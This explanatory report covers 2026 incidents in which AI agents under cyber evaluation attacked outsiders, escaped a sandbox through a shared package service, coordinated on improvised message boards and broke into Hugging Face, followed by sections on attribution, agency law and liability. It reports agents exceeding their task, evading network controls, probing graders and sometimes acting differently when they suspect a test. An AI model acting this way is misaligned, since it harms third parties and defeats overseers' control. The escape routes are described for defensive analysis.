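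Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a specified target. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and analysed the reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
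| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because the model might have gone further if the attack had been easier. OpenAI's models also do not follow the trend in Anthropic's models, since the newer GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery more often than its predecessors.

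The rates depend heavily on the scenario, so none of them is a general measure of how well a model respects limits. In Anthropic's own simulation of a challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, compared with the 1% and 0.3% in AISI's simulations.

A model's suspicion that it is in a test can distort such results in either direction. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. If a model instead suspects someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it would in real use.

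Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at detecting tests.

The same doubt applies to the weakened sandbox. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

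Operators also cannot dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model called its surroundings a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, the model appeared to believe it was in a simulation, although the work was real. An agent that makes this mistake in a company's live systems could treat real customer data as fake.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

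In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had good reasons for this, since the prompt contained a false statement, the connection was open by mistake, and the models pursued only the task they had received. By the end of August, Anthropic also attributed the incidents to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

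AISI's incident is strong evidence against a purely operational explanation. AISI deliberately provided internet access and does not list a false claim about that access among the causes, yet the same model attacked outsiders. The experiments also weaken that explanation, because better evidence that the targets were real often changed what Mythos 5 said without changing what it did.

The two explanations are compatible, since the harm required both an open connection and a model that would use it, but they suggest different remedies. Developers still have to find out why training produced this behaviour, and Anthropic has not identified a single root cause. Operators can close the connection in the meantime. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm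 whether or not models behave as expected.

Both organisations ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, which limits what the incidents show about ordinary use. Anthropic found that the filters on its generally available model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. But those filters are designed to detect hacking, so they would be unlikely to stop an agent that deletes a database with a valid token, as happened at PocketOS.

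METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. METR does not appear to have published findings on either case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses a different document and relies on that document alone. For now, the detailed analyses of both cases come from the organisations that ran the tests or built the models.

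## Closed boundaries weakened by shared services and credentials

The agents in Anthropic's and AISI's incidents had an open route to the internet. By contrast, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment whose software was meant to keep them offline. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### A container for each run and one permitted exception

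OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

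OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an intended design in which each run had its own container with a command line and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents often need to install software packages, so they could reach an internal package service, OpenAI's own instance of Artifactory. The service fetched packages from the internet and kept copies, so agents didn't have to contact public sites directly. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described installing packages as the only network access the test allowed. Some other research workloads could also read internet content through a centrally controlled web cache.

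Agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. The design included no channel for it, but they all used the same package service.

### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package service. This was convenient because every run needed the service for the same purpose, but it also gave every run the same authority, including write access. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to give this ordinary credential administrator access, and one of them created a lasting account for itself.

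Agents could write to a service that supplied packages, though they had no need to. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did not need a security flaw to do this, because they were using the credential OpenAI had given them.

The board also served as a memory that outlasted individual runs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how the agent that founded the main board in July passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more of its budget left. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

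Agents still had a shared memory after OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Two days later, agents started a new board in a part of the rebuilt service that accepted writes without any credential.

The permitted exception became a way out because the package service itself could reach the internet. Agents found flaws that let them make it send other requests on their behalf. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the service had become a confused deputy. Suppose N is the set of services an agent's network rules allow it to contact, and N(s) is the set that service s can contact. If the agent can make each of those services act for it, it can reach:

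N ∪ ⋃ N(s) for every service s in N

OpenAI had limited N to the package service, but N(s) for that service included the public internet.

The agents then gained further access through credentials that other people had left exposed. An operator can keep its own secrets out of a sandbox, but an agent with internet access can use any working credential it finds online. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the board. OpenAI also reported in its July updates that agents had used four accounts on four services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

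The exposed credentials belonged to ordinary users and did not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Agents combined them with flaws in those systems to run commands on 41 production servers. They went from one server process to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

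### Warnings from May to July

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues |
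| 4 July | The agents' heavy use brings the service down |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds the compromise, removes the shared credential, blocks known routes and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
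| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

The people who received the June alert traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The task gave the agents no authority over OpenAI's own package service, but such an alert is easy to discount because a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack.

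When the service went down a week later, the leaders responsible for the response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their team restricted the requests agents could make and fixed the flaw that had given them administrator access. The rebuild also erased the board, but only as a side effect. Agents could still write to the new service, which could still reach the internet.

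Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorted its security signals, a combination of which revealed the attack. The company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers. The intrusion happened mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

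On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and took over a machine that ran the package service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found and discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

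### Impossible tasks and 1,200 agents

Before the incident, OpenAI models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of these tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that the intended flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag in about 30% to 40% of the tasks.

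Impossible tasks gave agents both a reason to look elsewhere and more time to do so, because an agent stops when it solves its task but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. The 93% figure therefore combines the effects of difficulty and time, and limiting either might have helped.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main board between 8 and 13 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably.

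The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts.

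After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure while working on these tasks. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products than in its simpler test set-up. This suggests that instructions and product design can greatly affect an agent's behaviour, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and has not published the rates. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, for example, agents would still compromise outside infrastructure in about ten of every 10,000 runs, and they could pass what they found to other agents on a shared message board.

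### Four explanations

Software flaws were necessary for the break-in. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for the package service list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. But agents had built the first board without using any of them. Repairing one flaw at a time failed, since agents found another way to the internet within two days of the rebuild. An operator can't plan a boundary around flaws it doesn't know about, so it can only assume that some exist and limit what an agent gains by finding one.

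One agent's discovery became available to hundreds because the agents shared too much authority. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. The investigators caution that the value of this cooperation is hard to measure because some of it may have distracted the agents from their goals. Separate copies of the package service would have kept one agent's notes and credentials from reaching the others by that route.

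Training helps to explain why the agents kept looking for ways around their limits. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate software without seeing the original, had exploited its testing interface to reach the original and copy it, and had received a high reward. Such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

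The weak environment and the training probably reinforced each other. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, so the model may have learned to look for open boundaries. OpenAI does not claim that this caused the attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so the problem was not confined to the research model.

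OpenAI's clearest missed opportunity was to escalate sooner. If it had paused its cyber evaluations on 27 June until it understood the message board, the July attack would not have happened when and as it did. Agents might still have found the remaining flaws later, and OpenAI knew less then than it does now. But it could have paused a test with little disruption while it found out why agents were attacking its own systems. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

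The four explanations are compatible and differ mainly in who can act on them. A company that buys access to a model can give each run its own credential, keep runs from writing to a common store, and decide in advance who must stop an agent after an alert. It cannot change how the developer trained the model or find every flaw in its suppliers' software.

### Whether the incident was an outlier

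OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the main board. By late July, the company had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale in its review.

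However, none of the three conditions was surprising. A very hard benchmark could be expected to include some impossible tasks, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The July attack was unusual for its scale rather than for the agents' behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and agents in AISI's tests, which also ran other companies' models, left messages for each other on public websites.

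Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This group may have been especially willing, because agents that disliked what they saw could already have left. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task but continued anyway. One explained its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a person, but none did.

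People outside OpenAI have drawn broader lessons. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", which fits poorly with treating it as an outlier.

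Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. The company set the dates the independent investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the result. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI was forthcoming, but they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its later loss of control over its own systems. The account of the June alert therefore comes from OpenAI alone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised these terms and called for a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of America's transport accident investigators.

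### Controls that fail separately

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. The reason is that the chance of two controls failing together is:

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If two controls each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of cases. But if both rely on the same component, the second may be almost certain to fail when the first does, in which case it adds almost no protection. In OpenAI's environment, the separation between runs and the separation from the internet both relied on the package service, so an agent that could misuse that service could bypass both.

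On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network rules were a separate control, so they still blocked the agent after the sandbox had failed. The agent then got past them by exploiting the package service, which the rules allowed it to contact.

Detection also has to be independent of the systems it monitors. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI has not reported that agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but storing them where a compromised research system could read them exposed another safeguard to the agents.

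An agent that can find an unknown flaw in a package service is also more likely to find one in a virtual machine or a firewall. Two products do not fail independently if the same agent can defeat both, even if they come from different companies. The 0.25% figure does not account for this because it is calculated as if failures were chance events. Extra layers still help because the agent has to spend time on each one and may trigger an alert, though an alert is only useful if somebody responds.

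OpenAI has removed the package service from the research environment involved in the incident. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with network controls at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. These workloads may access the internet, directly or indirectly, only through a cached service that some tasks need. This exception is narrower, but it is still a shared service that OpenAI has to protect. Many tasks could manage with a fixed, read-only set of packages and no way to fetch more, though an agent that needed a missing package would fail.

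OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which did not cover these evaluations in July. It says the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that they would detect an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have helped little if staff had again let the evaluation continue. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

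These changes have delayed OpenAI's research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Smaller organisations may find several layers of isolation too expensive for everyday work. They can save money by giving an agent access to fewer services, because they then have fewer to defend.

The agents that a boundary must contain are likely to become more capable. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and that its own Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities. Designers should therefore assume that an agent can find unknown flaws in any service it is allowed to contact.

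## Who answers for what an agent does

After an agent causes harm, someone has to establish who authorised the action and who should bear the loss. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge by that person afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

### The record of one purchase

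In one example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. The agent hands the task to a booking agent, which finds a fare of $847 and charges the user's stored card. An ordinary log at the payment service would contain little more than the card, amount, airline, time and credential.

| Property | What the ordinary log offers | What a full record adds |
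|---|---|---|
| Traceable to a person | The cardholder and a valid credential | The user, the operator, both agents and each handover between them |
| Within the delegation | The amount and the airline | The user's request, the $1,500 limit, the date and destination, and the rule that allowed the charge |
| Open to challenge | Confirmation that the charge succeeded | The fares the booking agent received, and any approval the user gave |

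Suppose the user later finds the same flight for $790. Nobody could tell from the payment log that the user had asked for the cheapest fare, or why the agent missed it. With the full record, an investigator could check whether the search results included the $790 fare. If they did, the booking agent chose badly. If not, either the search tool was at fault or the fare appeared later.

Surapani and colleagues call it an "attribution gap" when a request carries a valid credential but nobody can connect it to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The other 72% may be able to do so in some environments.

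A token that names both the user and the agent solves part of the problem, but it does not contain the request or the search results. Digital signatures help prove who passed authority to whom, but a signature proves only that the holder of a key approved something. It cannot prove that the user intended this particular charge, because a model's reasoning led from the request to the charge.

The record also has to survive an agent that can reach it. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

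hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose result changes if either does. If an agent alters an old entry, the fingerprints from that entry onward no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the operator should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent cannot write.

A full record creates a privacy problem, since it may hold the user's travel plans, card details and other personal data in one place. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields and restricting who may read them. They do not say what each company must keep when several are involved, or whose log should prevail if the logs disagree.

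### Authority in agency law

Courts have long had to decide when one person's act binds another. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Here, "legal agent" means such a person, as distinct from a software agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines the main ways a legal agent's act can bind the principal. Suppose a company employs a travel clerk and privately tells the clerk to spend no more than $1,500 on a flight.

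The clerk has actual authority to make a purchase if they reasonably believe, from what the company has communicated to them, that the company wants it. That authority covers a ticket at $847 but not one at $1,700.

The clerk may still have apparent authority to buy the $1,700 ticket. This requires the airline to reasonably believe, based on something the company did, such as presenting the clerk as its buyer, that the clerk is authorized to buy it. The clerk's own assurance is not enough. If the airline knew about the limit, its belief would be unreasonable and the company would not be bound.

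Ratification is approval given after the act. If the company learns what the clerk paid and uses the ticket anyway, the purchase counts as authorised from the start. The company has to know the material facts, and it cannot accept the ticket while rejecting the price.

If courts applied these rules to software by analogy, an agent's grant would correspond to actual authority, and its credential would be relevant to apparent authority. PocketOS and Railway disagree about how clearly Railway had explained the token's scope, and the answer would then affect whether Railway could reasonably believe that its customer allowed the deletion.

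Ratification depends on good records. A user who keeps the Tokyo ticket without knowing that the agent also gave their passport details to a reseller has not ratified the disclosure.

### Legal agent or instrument

American law mostly treats software as its user's tool. A comment in the *Restatement* says that a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent, and that the person using it bears the consequences of a malfunction, even one nobody anticipated.

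Electronic-transactions law starts from the same position. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe it as a tool of whoever uses it. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A buyer therefore cannot escape a contract just because software made it, but a court may still have to decide whether the software was acting for the buyer.

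The Uniform Act also lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them and the person acts promptly. This rule protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but it is much less clear that it protects one whose own agent orders the wrong quantity.

Treating software purely as an instrument can be harsh on users. If the agent bought a $1,700 ticket despite its limit, the user could be bound as though they had bought it themselves. Chopra and White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts could treat some software as a legal agent without making it a person. The user could then reject a purchase outside both the agent's actual and apparent authority. A human clerk who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the airline or the employer, but software can neither agree to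 such a duty nor pay.

Full legal personhood would not solve this problem unless someone gave the software assets. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the European Commission consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but this did not become EU law. Critics feared that manufacturers would use the status to shift their liability onto machines without assets.

The 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from the UN's trade law commission, offers a compromise. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, but the other party cannot rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. This gives users much of the protection that agency law would, without requiring anyone to decide software's legal status. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

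The earlier case of *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows why "expected" is a difficult word here. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered currency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges looked at what the programmer knew and believed, because the program was deterministic and did only what the programmer had told it to do. No programmer chose a language model's responses in this way.

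### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and later developments

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

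Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. In February 2024 it found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal did not have to decide who is liable when software spends a customer's money or changes an account.

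California has since ruled out the defence that Air Canada seemed to be making. Under a state law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

A company that supplies software can also be a legal agent, even if the software cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

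### The user's permission and the service's permission

An agent that works in a user's account needs the user's permission to act for them. It may also need the service's permission to access the account, and neither permission implies the other.

| | The service allows it | The service forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| The user authorised it | Booking the $847 flight | Perplexity's assistant shopping on Amazon |
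| The user did not authorise it | The deletion at PocketOS | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face |

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon at the user's request. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the release that the assistant was not allowed in its store. Perplexity did not have the assistant identify itself in the line of text that a browser sends to describe itself. Doing so would have let Amazon block the assistant.

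Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity replied that none of its computers ever contacted Amazon's, and compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout.

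On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the ruling relied on a 2016 case against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

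The appeal judges concentrated on who had entered Amazon's computers. A news report on Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung's suggestion that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. The panel settled on a different description and lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned as follows:

1. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one with access.
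2. The question is therefore whether Perplexity used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers.
3. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering them.
4. The user accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

Smith added that courts should interpret an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

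The panel did not need to decide whether a user's permission overrides a service's refusal. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the access question as one that courts had not ruled on before. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the district court's reasoning shockingly poor and concluded that the appeal judges seemed to agree.

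The ruling's reasoning depends heavily on the route the requests take, and it does not establish a general right for users to send agents wherever they like. If Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre, its computers would contact Amazon directly and the third step would fail, even though the user's instruction, the purchase and Amazon's objection could all be the same. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity might gain entry by exercising more control over the assistant.

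In August, Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI product, from its store. The appeal settled only the temporary order, so Amazon can still try to prove its case on a fuller record.

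### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack anyone, but the suit concerns the company's own decisions and public statements. It does not depend on whether the agents had authority to act for OpenAI.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their usual protections, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure and closely monitored testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI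 told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each customer who received a misleading promise as a violation. The orders about how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the penalties to a company of its size.

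In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and supplied mostly public information.

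Pusateri's point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that it met its industry's normal standards, but it also supports Bonta's claim that the danger was foreseeable. OpenAI's better argument is that expecting agents to probe their environment is different from expecting hundreds of them to cooperate in an attack on another company. The June alert weakens this argument for the weeks that followed, because some OpenAI staff already knew about the agents' message board. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

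### Who should bear the loss

OpenAI developed the model, ran the agents and set the task, so California does not have to divide responsibility among several companies. Most disputes will involve more parties. In the Tokyo booking, the parties could include the user, the travel company that operates the agent (the "deployer" in much legal writing), the model's developer, and the payment service that issued the credential.

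The case for holding the user responsible is that the user chose to delegate, benefits when the agent works, and is the only one who knows what the task was for. Holding the user responsible also fits the instrument view and gives sellers certainty about who is responsible. But a consumer who asks for the cheapest flight cannot inspect the agent's software or tell whether planted instructions have redirected it. Making the user pay would also give the companies that could prevent such errors less reason to do so.

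The operator usually has much more control, since it selects the tools, supplies the credentials and decides which actions need approval. It can also spread the cost of occasional errors across its customers. But it cannot retrain the model or examine how the developer trained it. A small travel firm might follow all the developer's instructions and still face a large claim because of behaviour that only the developer could have discovered.

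That points towards the developer, which can correct a fault once for everyone. Bonta makes the related argument that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's unsafe experiments. In the EU, a directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 extends strict liability for defective products to software, so an injured consumer would not have to prove negligence. It covers lost data only if the data was not used for professional purposes, which would exclude a company's production database. But the danger often comes from a combination of model and permissions that the developer never chose, which makes it hard to justify holding the developer responsible for every loss. For example, a model that occasionally guesses wrongly may be harmless with a read-only token but disastrous with one that can delete everything.

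A service that issues an over-broad credential may be able to prevent the loss most cheaply. American courts sometimes judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a separate permission for deletions would cost a service $100,000 to build and would prevent a 20% chance of a $2 million loss among its customers. The expected loss of $400,000 exceeds the cost of the permission, so leaving it out looks negligent. However, the service did not choose to run an agent, and it may have offered a narrower credential that the customer ignored. If services had to pay for the mistakes of other companies' agents, many would try to keep agents out, as Amazon did.

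Claims by outsiders should start with the operator, because it decided to connect a particular model to a particular credential. The operator should then be able to recover its loss from a developer whose model was defective or a service that concealed what a token could do. A business that runs its own agent, as PocketOS did, is both user and operator. A consumer using a company's assistant is only a user, and should not have to pay for losses caused by the company's choice of tools.

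This arrangement would often fail if suppliers' contracts capped what the operator could recover from them. It also requires evidence from several companies. In the Tokyo booking, the travel company would need its own record of the request and the limit, the developer's record of what the model produced, and the payment service's record of what the credential allowed. Each company would have a reason to disclose only the entries that favoured it.
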